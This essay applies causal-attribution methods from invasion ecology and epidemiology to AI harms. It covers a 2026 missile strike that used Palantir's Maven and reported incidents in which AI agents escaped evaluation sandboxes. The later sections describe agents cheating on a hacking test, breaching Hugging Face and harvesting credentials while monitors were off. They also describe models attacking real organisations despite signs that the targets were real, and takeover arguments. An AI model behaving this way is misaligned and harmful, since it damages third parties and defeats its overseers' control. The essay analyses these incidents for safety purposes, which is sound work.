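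When conservationists returned burrowing bettongs to the mainland, the animals survived only inside fenced areas where the predators had been removed, or where foxes had been removed and cats heavily reduced. The same has happened with other species. Australia now has 140 islands and fenced reserves without cats or foxes, which support 250 populations of 27 vulnerable species.

Wallach and Lundgren argued that islands and reserves differ from the mainland in other ways, and that native predators can also make reintroductions fail. They also think the fate of reintroduced animals has no bearing on why the species died out, which goes too far. Like a removal experiment, a fence shows whether the invader is keeping a native species out now. It can't prove what happened in 1920, but if a predator keeps a species out of its old habitat today, it is a very plausible reason the species disappeared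 from there.

Wallach and Lundgren discuss a study in which researchers counted plains rats along a line running from inside a predator-proof fence to the land outside. The rats were common inside and became rare abruptly at the fence, although they could pass through it. Wallach and Lundgren accept that predators were evidently responsible there, but not that a single line of counts explains the decline of a whole species.

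Wallach and Lundgren have written that foxes and cats have been blamed largely on the basis of expert opinion. They are right that the evidence for many individual species is thin, and that an assessor's rating can become a statistic without anyone having studied the animals. But evidence from islands and fenced areas makes a strong case that these predators were a major cause of the losses overall, even if no one can prove it for each species.

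Woinarski and colleagues accept that overgrazing, changed fire patterns, disease and the killing of dingoes contributed to some losses and probably made predation worse. Wallach and Lundgren are still persuaded that killing dingoes, which suppress foxes and cats, allowed these smaller predators to drive species extinct. If so, foxes and cats would be back-seat drivers where dingoes were killed.

Even if foxes and cats did not cause an extinction, another invasive species may have. Woinarski and colleagues attribute nine of the 40 extinctions to causes other than foxes and cats, but in five of those nine they name other alien animals, including black rats and a wolf snake.

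The dispute matters a great deal to Australia but has little effect on the global totals. Wallach and Lundgren examined 18 extinct mammals whose loss others had blamed on foxes or cats. If invaders played no part in those 18 extinctions, the share of 2017 Red List extinctions that invaders contributed to would fall from 32% to about 30%.

### What the passenger argument would remove from the tallies

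An extinction tally should exclude passengers and count back-seat drivers as contributing causes but not as sole causes. When assessors have listed an invader together with farming or logging, the codes do not show whether it was a passenger or a back-seat driver.

The harshest correction would be to treat every invader listed with another cause as a passenger. That would cut the extinctions linked to invaders in the 2017 Red List from 300 to 126, or from 63% to 27% of those with a recorded cause. Under Peh and Bird's stricter rule, only 84 would remain.

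That correction removes too much. The most common cause listed alongside invaders is hunting and other use of wild species, and rats that eat a bird's eggs still harm it when people also hunt it. Removing only the extinctions that assessors also linked to farming would leave about 235 of the 300. Even this would wrongly exclude extinctions in which an invader made the effects of farming worse. Recounting the codes cannot settle how to divide responsibility for those losses.

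The correction could also remove too little, since "only cause" just means that assessors recorded no other. An invader can look like the sole cause of an extinction because nobody noticed that people had already cleared most of the forest. Islands often had other causes of extinction. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, lists forest clearing and domestic animals alongside invaders as main causes of island extinctions.

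The passenger argument is least plausible for native species that were still common when a new predator arrived, then quickly vanished except where the predator was absent. On St Francis Island, off South Australia, a small bettong was so abundant that it came into a homestead to eat scraps. People released cats to get rid of it, and it died out. The *Partula* snails and the robust white-eye also disappeared soon after a predator arrived. Even Gurevitch and Padilla accepted a strong link between the brown tree snake, accidentally introduced to Guam, and the loss of the island's native vertebrates.

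The passenger explanation is much more plausible for plants that compete with other plants, like the grasses in the Garry oak meadows, but such plants account for very few of the extinctions linked to invaders. Of the 13 kinds of invader that Smith found linked to more than five extinctions, only one was a plant, the cinnamon tree, with six. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found a similar pattern for vertebrates (Zimmer 2008). Predators accounted for four-fifths of the extinctions linked to invaders, and there was little sign that competitors had caused any. Most of the global extinctions blamed on invaders would therefore still be attributed to them even if every invasive grass turned out to be a passenger.

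## Dividing responsibility among causes that interact

People who want to know whether an invader or habitat damage caused a decline often ask what percentage was due to each. That question has one answer if the two causes act separately, but it may have several or none if they interact, as a back-seat driver and the disturbance it depends on do.

In the example of the meadow with 20 native species, disturbance alone eliminated 4, the invader alone eliminated none, and the two together eliminated 10. Keeping the invader out of the disturbed meadow would have saved 6 species. Preventing the disturbance would have saved all 10, because the invader does no harm on undisturbed ground. Counted this way, the invader caused 60% of the losses and the disturbance caused 100%, which adds up to 16 species even though only 10 were lost.

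The arithmetic is correct. Six species disappeared only because both causes were present, so preventing either one would have saved them, and the total counts them twice. If disturbance had eliminated 4 species and the invader another 6, each whether or not the other was present, the shares would be 40% and 60% under any method.

### Component causes

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases, and Kenneth Rothman proposed an approach to it in 1976. *Educational note* quotes his definition of a cause as something that, alone or with other causes, starts or permits a sequence of events leading to the effect. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the effect inevitable, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one of them.

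In the meadow, 4 species disappeared because of disturbance and whatever made them sensitive to it. The loss of the other 6 required a larger set of conditions, including both disturbance and the invader. Preventing disturbance would therefore have saved all 10 species.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the double counting with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, giving up smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Giving up alcohol would cut it to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142%, and with more causes the total could rise without limit.

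The percentages of cases that different causes contribute to can add up to more than 100%, and people often forget this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work contributed to as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this objection wrongly assumes that each case has only one cause. The 40% may still have been too high, but the critics needed other evidence to show it. Similarly, showing that farming contributed to 80% of native losses does not show that invaders contributed to at most 20%.

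The component-cause model also explains how the same invader can look powerful in one region and harmless in another. In the example, each disturbed meadow loses 6 species to the invader and each undisturbed meadow loses none. If the invader spread to every meadow in a region where people have disturbed 90% of them, the average loss would be 5.4 species per meadow. If people had disturbed only 10%, the average would be 0.6, though the plant and the way it competes are the same.

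*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* argues that the model is more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data, because several mechanisms can fit the same observed effect. The 6 extra losses in the meadow, for example, could have occurred because disturbance let the invader multiply or because disturbance weakened the natives. *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary* (Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz, 2010) defends the model against the epidemiologist Charlie Poole, who questioned whether it adds anything to simply comparing what would happen with and without each cause.

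That comparison can miss causes that speed up a loss. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note that people have used attributable shares in lawsuits as the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains that Greenland and Robins separated excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. Suppose disturbance alone would have eliminated its 4 species in 50 years, but the invader sped this up to 5. Someone counting losses after 60 years would attribute those 4 to disturbance alone, even though the invader contributed to all 10 losses.

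### Making the shares add up

One way to avoid double counting is to add the causes one at a time and credit each with the extra losses it brings, but the result depends on the order. If disturbance comes first, it accounts for 4 losses and the invader for the other 6. If the invader comes first, it accounts for none and disturbance for all 10.

Assigning responsibility in the order in which things happened, which in this meadow means starting with disturbance, gives disturbance no responsibility for making the invader harmful. The reverse order gives the invader no responsibility at all, although keeping it out would have saved 6 species.

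The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, and it works equally well for losses. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. In the meadow there are two orders:

disturbance = (4 + 10) / 2 = 7

invader = (6 + 0) / 2 = 3

The shares now add up to 10. The rule also gives equal shares to causes that have identical effects and no share to a cause that never changes the outcome, so a passenger would get none.

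The Shapley average assigns disturbance the 4 losses it causes alone and splits the other 6 equally between disturbance and the invader. Both causes were necessary for those 6 losses, so nothing about the meadow requires an equal split, and further study of the plants would not provide evidence for one.

The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the causes. Suppose the disturbance was a combination of ploughing and grazing, and that each did harm only when the other was present, with or without the invader. Three causes can be added in six orders, and the invader adds its 6 losses only in the two orders where it comes last. Its share is now 2 species, while ploughing and grazing get 4 each. Counting the disturbance as two causes instead of one has reduced the invader's share from 30% to 20%.

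Shapley shares are useful when people want a consistent rule for dividing something, such as the cost of restoring the meadow. They are a poor guide to the effect of removing a cause. Removing the invader would save 6 species, twice its Shapley share.

### Shares of variation

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that dividing up interacting causes is often meaningless. When two bricklayers build a wall together, the number of bricks each has laid shows how much he contributed. But when one worker lays all the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin thought it made even less sense to divide a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

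When causes interact, scientists usually avoid dividing responsibility among them and instead measure how much of the variation between individuals is associated with each factor, using an analysis of variance. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which population they study.

The table shows how large the difference can be in the meadow example. It gives the share of the variation in native losses that an analysis of variance would assign to each factor, assuming that the invader is in half of the meadows people have disturbed and half of those they haven't, and that the losses stay at 0, 4, 0 and 10.

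| Meadows disturbed | Disturbance | Invader | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The invader behaves the same way in every row. Where people have disturbed every meadow equally, disturbance explains none of the variation in species loss, even though no species would have disappeared without it.

Lewontin made the same criticism of path analysis, which researchers used in the Californian and Iberian fish surveys. A survey of heavily dammed rivers may therefore assign more of the variation to alien fish than a survey that includes many undammed rivers, even if the fish do the same harm in both. Likewise, the finding that alien plants explain only 1 or 2% of the variation in native species across Europe depends partly on how many of the plots the plants had invaded.

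Lewontin preferred to record what happens under each combination of causes. Geneticists call such a record a norm of reaction when the causes are genes and environments. The four counts in the meadow are a record of this kind, and a manager can use them to predict the effect of any treatment without calculating shares. Lewontin accepted that shares of variation describe the causes properly when their effects add up, but he thought scientists assumed far too readily that they do.

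Other critics think Lewontin's argument needs repair. Taylor (2006), in *“The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes” Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly distinguish the effects that an analysis of variance estimates from the measurable factors behind them, such as the nutrients in a field. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that analysis of variance is a bad measure of causal strength, but proposes a different measure. A local answer can also be useful. Someone who manages only the remaining Garry oak meadows may want to know why they differ from one another, whether or not the answer holds elsewhere.

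The philosopher Elliott Sober took up Lewontin's problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), contrasting living things with particles in Newtonian physics. When gravity and an electrical force act on the same particle, each contributes a definite amount to its acceleration because their effects add together. Genes and fertiliser do not contribute separate amounts to a plant's height in this way. Sober also distinguished how much a cause contributed in one case from how much difference it makes across a population.

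His standard is hard to apply in ecology, where effects may add up only within limits. Two causes that each eliminate 6 of the meadow's 20 species could together eliminate 12, but two that each eliminate 12 could not together eliminate 24.

### Degrees of responsibility

Removing a cause can also fail to show that it mattered. Suppose ploughing and the invasive grass would each have been enough to eliminate a lily. Preventing only one would not have saved the lily, so a simple with-and-without comparison implies that neither was a cause. If researchers removed only the grass, the lily would not recover, and the grass would look like a passenger.

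The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper from 2004, proposed a measure that handles such cases. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. If the smallest such number is N, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive and each has a responsibility of 1. For the lily, ploughing and grass each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each would make a difference only if the other were absent.

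In the 20-species meadow, disturbance and the invader each score 1 for the 6 species whose decline required both causes. For the other 4, disturbance scores 1 and the invader scores 0. The two scores for a species need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of responsibility.

People seem to assign responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players in a group had to count triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple with-and-without comparison did. However, this is evidence about human judgement, and people may judge badly.

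Chockler and Halpern acknowledged that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, because it shows how close a cause came to being decisive, not how much it contributed. A candidate's only supporter in a 1–0 vote scores 1, and so does each of the 100 supporters in a 100–99 vote, though many people would say that each voter is less responsible in the second case. Halpern was working on a version that used the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases.

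The verdict also depends on which causes someone includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that a model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking causes lung cancer. Two reasonable models of the same events can disagree, and there may be no single right one. Halpern considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. But a precise score can also hide a doubtful assumption. The Guadiana survey left out farmers' water use, so no scoring method could have given that cause its share of responsibility.

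### Direct causes, blame and the best place to intervene

Even an agreed measure of causal contribution would not settle which cause came closest to the harm, who deserves blame or what to change.

The proximate cause is the one that acts most directly, while the ultimate cause lies further back. A dam may be the ultimate cause of a native fish's decline, and bass that eat the fish the proximate cause. People tend to pick out whatever acted last. Rothman and Greenland compare this with treating a switch as the only cause of a light coming on, and forgetting the wiring and the bulb until one of them fails. An early cause can matter as much as a late one, and the two can interact even when they are years apart. In another of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip.

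Blame depends on what people knew or should have known. Cats killed the bettongs of St Francis Island, but the people who released the cats for that purpose are to blame. A farmer who sowed orchard grass for cattle in 1880 may have contributed to the loss of camas with no reason to expect it.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, knowing that only one of their rifles holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern admit that the definition leaves out intentions and alternatives, so it covers only part of what people mean by moral blame.

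Courts don't always divide responsibility either. Chockler and Halpern note that under the American rule of joint and several liability, someone harmed by two wrongdoers can recover the full damages from either one. In the legal analysis *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld shows that calling one cause "more important" than another can mean several things, so it is an unreliable basis for dividing damages unless the court specifies which meaning it intends.

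The best cause to act on can differ from the one most responsible for the decline, because shares of responsibility don't account for what each remedy costs or whether it is still possible. Doctors prevent the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria can cause by changing the patient's diet, even though many people think of this inherited disorder as purely genetic. In the meadow, preventing the disturbance would save the most species, but if the land is already being ploughed and the owner won't stop, removing the invader may be the only useful option.

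### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir that helps commanders process intelligence and targets.

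None of the reports suggests that Maven pursued its own goals or escaped anyone's control. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes no official who thinks so, and former officials said that AI-supported systems in the war largely did what people had programmed them to do. The dispute is over how much an AI system contributed to a failure by the people using it.

The Pentagon had not published its own account by mid-October 2026. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish the findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian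 Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November elections.

Public information therefore comes from press accounts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says that the unreleased review found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Its headline blames only the last of these. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) adds that commanders bypassed database warnings that their target intelligence was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, but it was relaying a report by CNN.

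Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Palantir's denial and the reported findings could both be true. Software can work as designed and still be a component cause if the strike would not have happened without it. Fault requires more, such as a defect or a design whose dangers the company should have foreseen.

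Suppose that all four reported factors were necessary for the strike: the old intelligence, the staff cuts, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on AI. Changing any one would have prevented it, so a with-and-without comparison would make each responsible for 100% of the deaths, and each would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The Shapley average would give each 25%. But someone could reasonably treat the staff cuts and the bypassed warnings as one failure to check targets properly. That would leave three causes and raise AI's share to 33% without any new fact about the strike.

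But if officers would have struck the same building from an old paper list, the AI made no difference and its share is zero. The important question is therefore what would have happened without Maven, which can't be expressed as a percentage.

The AI could most plausibly have mattered by speeding up the strikes. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor reports a concern that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up with them. An analyst might have noticed that the intelligence was old if the pace had been slower, and the fast pace might have done no harm at this site if the intelligence had been current. If both are true, the old data and the speed interacted much as the disturbance and the invader did in the meadow, and the deaths can't be divided between them.

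To test this, investigators would need to compare how often staff caught outdated entries with and without Maven, for intelligence of about the same age. A single strike can't provide that comparison, though the military's records of thousands of other targets might.

Blame depends more on the warnings. If commanders knew the intelligence might be out of date and went ahead without checking it, they had good reason to expect that some targets would be wrong, and their blame would be heavy even if the software also contributed. Palantir's blame would depend on what it knew about how officers used the system and whether it had made the warnings too easy to bypass.

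The best remedy need not address the cause most to blame. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, which would require training and enough time to apply it. The Pentagon could also have the software block any target whose intelligence is older than a set limit until an analyst rechecks that intelligence. That might be the cheapest way to prevent another such strike, even if the software worked as Palantir intended and the officers who bypassed the warnings deserve most of the blame.

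## Whether rogue AI would cause harm itself or depend on human-made weaknesses

The Minab strike was apparently not a case of rogue AI, but AI systems did act outside anyone's control in other cases in 2026. AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet while companies were testing the agents' hacking ability, and broke into real organisations' computer systems. These cases can help show whether a rogue AI would be a driver, a passenger or a back-seat driver, but only if the three models lead to different predictions about AI.

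### What each model predicts

A rogue AI was a passenger if the harm would have happened without it. It was a driver if the harm would not have happened without it and it could have done the same harm in a well-defended world. It was a back-seat driver if the harm required both the AI and weak defenses.

Suppose criminals break into 30 of every 100 weakly defended networks each year, and 2 of every 100 hardened ones. The table shows how many break-ins there would be if a rogue AI were also attacking them.

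| Role of the rogue AI | Weakly defended networks | Hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| No rogue AI | 30 | 2 |
| Passenger | 30 | 2 |
| Back-seat driver | 80 | 2 |
| Driver | 80 | 80 |

A passenger might break into many networks, but only those that criminals would have entered anyway.

The answer depends heavily on what "well-defended" means. Almost every break-in uses a flaw, and people wrote or approved most of the software. If every flaw counts as a human-made weakness, no AI could be a driver. The driver model is testable only if someone sets the standard of defence before the attack, for example by requiring a network to follow current best practice. An AI that breaks into a network that meets that standard is a driver for practical purposes, because the owners had done what anyone could reasonably ask.

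The same questions apply to institutions. A rogue AI that used forged evidence to discredit an election would be a back-seat driver if it could succeed only where voters already distrusted the people counting the votes.

### The arguments for each model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the driver model in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would find ways to win that its opponents had never considered. Similarly, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict its moves. If they are right, fixing known weaknesses would give little protection, because the AI could find unknown ones, persuade people to help it or develop technology nobody had prepared for.

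*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ideas that often support such arguments. One is that an AI can be highly intelligent whatever its final goal is. The other is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The example does not require society to be fragile beforehand.

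The argument is strongest for an AI with an enormous advantage over people and weaker for one only somewhat better than human experts. Chess may also be a poor guide, because both players start with equal pieces, while the owners of a network start in control of it, can disconnect it and may have AI of their own. The argument is also hard to test, because if an AI failed against good defences, supporters could always reply that it was not yet capable enough.

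Research on catastrophes has its own version of the back-seat driver model. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers on human extinction had concentrated on hazards and paid too little attention to how vulnerable societies are to them. An earthquake, for example, kills far more people in a city of badly built houses than in one built to withstand it.

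Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI. Under the paper's "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The main illustration is an imagined 2040 in which forged media have made public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario shows that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is.

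Kasirzadeh contrasts this path with a sudden, decisive catastrophe, but this is not the same as the distinction between drivers and back-seat drivers. A sudden catastrophe could still depend on existing weaknesses, and in the 2040 scenario AI systems cause much of the weakness themselves, as cheatgrass does when it makes fires more frequent. If those systems were mostly ordinary products that people had chosen to use, a rogue AI that appeared at the end would be a back-seat driver. If a drought or a bank failure would soon have caused the same collapse, the rogue AI would be closer to a passenger.

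*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. A rogue AI that appeared afterwards might add little harm, like alien grass in a meadow where ploughing had already destroyed the camas.

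Cybersecurity also offers a good argument for the passenger model. After agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities, and that people might use them for deliberate attacks. Criminals with AI tools might then break into most weak networks before any rogue AI reached them. This argument is stronger for theft than for harm so widespread that it would also ruin the attackers. Few criminals would gain from a permanent collapse of the power grid, so a rogue AI that caused one would probably be doing something no one else was about to do.

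### A test against a hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then tested OpenAI's models on a much harder network called Zero Energy. This network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table shows the results.

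| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the oldest) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is the best evidence so far for the driver model, because AISI decided how well to defend the network before the models attacked it. The network followed many recommended practices, but the two newer models still found ways in that nobody had intended. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies this kind of behaviour, though from far more capable systems.

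OpenAI's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", comes close to defining a driver. It applies to a model that can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Constantin reports that AISI thought its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

However, the test was easier than a real attack because the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

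The lack of a security team matters most. In July, AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours, so a team that responded to alerts within an hour or two might have stopped many of its runs.

It matters less that the safeguards were off, because a rogue AI might well be running without them, as the agents in that summer's break-ins were. The safeguards are meant to stop the public from using the model for attacks, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

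The effect of the head start is hard to judge. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the error can't explain the difference between the models, though it may have helped the newer models succeed faster or more often.

AISI changed the model but kept the network fixed, so it ran, in effect, half of a factorial experiment. The comparison shows that greater capability took models from always failing to reliably succeeding on this network. It doesn't show how much the newer models still depended on the remaining weaknesses. To measure that, AISI would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra against the same network with and without a security team, and with and without the flaws it had used. If it succeeded in 11 of 12 runs against an alert team, it would look like a driver, whereas only 1 success would make it look like a back-seat driver. Runs with skilled human attackers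 would show how much of the harm to expect without AI.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, is closer to a two-way comparison. It gives the success rates of two models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
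| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model gained 49 percentage points on the easy targets, 22 on the hard ones and nothing on the hardest. The extra capability helped most on the easiest targets, which fits the back-seat driver model. But a target can be hard because the attack takes many steps, rather than because its owners protected it well. The older model did slightly better on hard targets than on easy ones, so the labels may not measure what stops an AI from succeeding.

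AISI also gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it, much as King and Tschinkel planted mature fire ant colonies in intact forest. Both experiments measure what an invader can do once someone puts it there. AISI's experiment did not test whether AI agents would go where nobody had sent them, but the events of that summer provide some evidence on this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

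In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had found a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the sandboxes and used it to get online. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data before its security team detected and stopped them.

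OpenAI's August report gives several causes, some in the agents and some in their surroundings. The agents tended to cheat, and training had reinforced similar cheating in the model mainly responsible. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

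OpenAI ran the test without the protections that its public products have, and its automated monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, were not running. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, including unknown software flaws and some users' passwords or access keys that were publicly exposed.

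The passenger model fits this case poorly. Someone else might have used the exposed credentials, but the agents also found flaws that neither company knew about, and there is no sign that anyone else was about to exploit those flaws.

Choosing between the other two models is harder. The escape from the sandbox looks like a driver's work, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents made their own way out. The rest of the break-in depended on monitors not running and nobody following up a warning. If the monitors had been running and someone had followed up the warning, the agents might still have escaped, but people would probably have stopped them sooner. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

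OpenAI also ran something like the missing half of the factorial experiment. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Because only the model's surroundings changed, this is strong evidence that the harm depended on how people had set the agents up. But the change reduced how often the model attacked without making the targets harder to break into, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model attacked anyway.

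Agents in the same situation also behaved differently from one another. Some recognised that they were attacking a real company without permission and refused to take part. One had similar doubts but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead.

### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments, had left a connection open by mistake. The models used basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of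 the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed.

The passenger model is more plausible here than at Hugging Face. These targets were so poorly secured that an ordinary criminal might eventually have broken into them, though nobody knows whether one would have.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. But after a fuller investigation, which found a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had explained away clear signs that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

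Yet Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two conclusions are compatible because the incidents required both an open connection and an AI that would ignore the evidence, as the back-seat driver model predicts.

An OpenAI model behaved much like Anthropic's when the same kind of weakness was present, which is some further evidence that the open connection mattered. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had attacked a real website during a test that Irregular ran, after a similar mistake left the model connected to the internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, as in one of Anthropic's cases.

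Other comparisons show that the model matters too. AISI had its own incident in July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's finding that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. On the same challenge, 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, although a fair comparison would also need the number of runs for each model.

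Anthropic made a more controlled comparison by simulating the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But newer models are not always safer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out one type of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model's ability to do harm and its tendency to do it can therefore change in different directions.

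These incidents are limited evidence about a rogue AI with goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents went further. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group, but they had started out trying to pass a test. In every case, people had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The companies were also describing their own failures, so they had a reason to emphasise causes they could fix. That makes Anthropic's change of mind more convincing, since it moved the blame towards the models it sells.

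### How far the comparison with invasive species holds

People make both the AI and the weaknesses it uses. Farmers likewise both ploughed the meadows and sowed the orchard grass, but they didn't design the grass, whereas developers shape an AI's tendencies through training. OpenAI trained the agents, built the sandbox and left the monitors off. Calling its agents drivers would mean that the decisions about training mattered more than the decisions about defence, but people would still be responsible.

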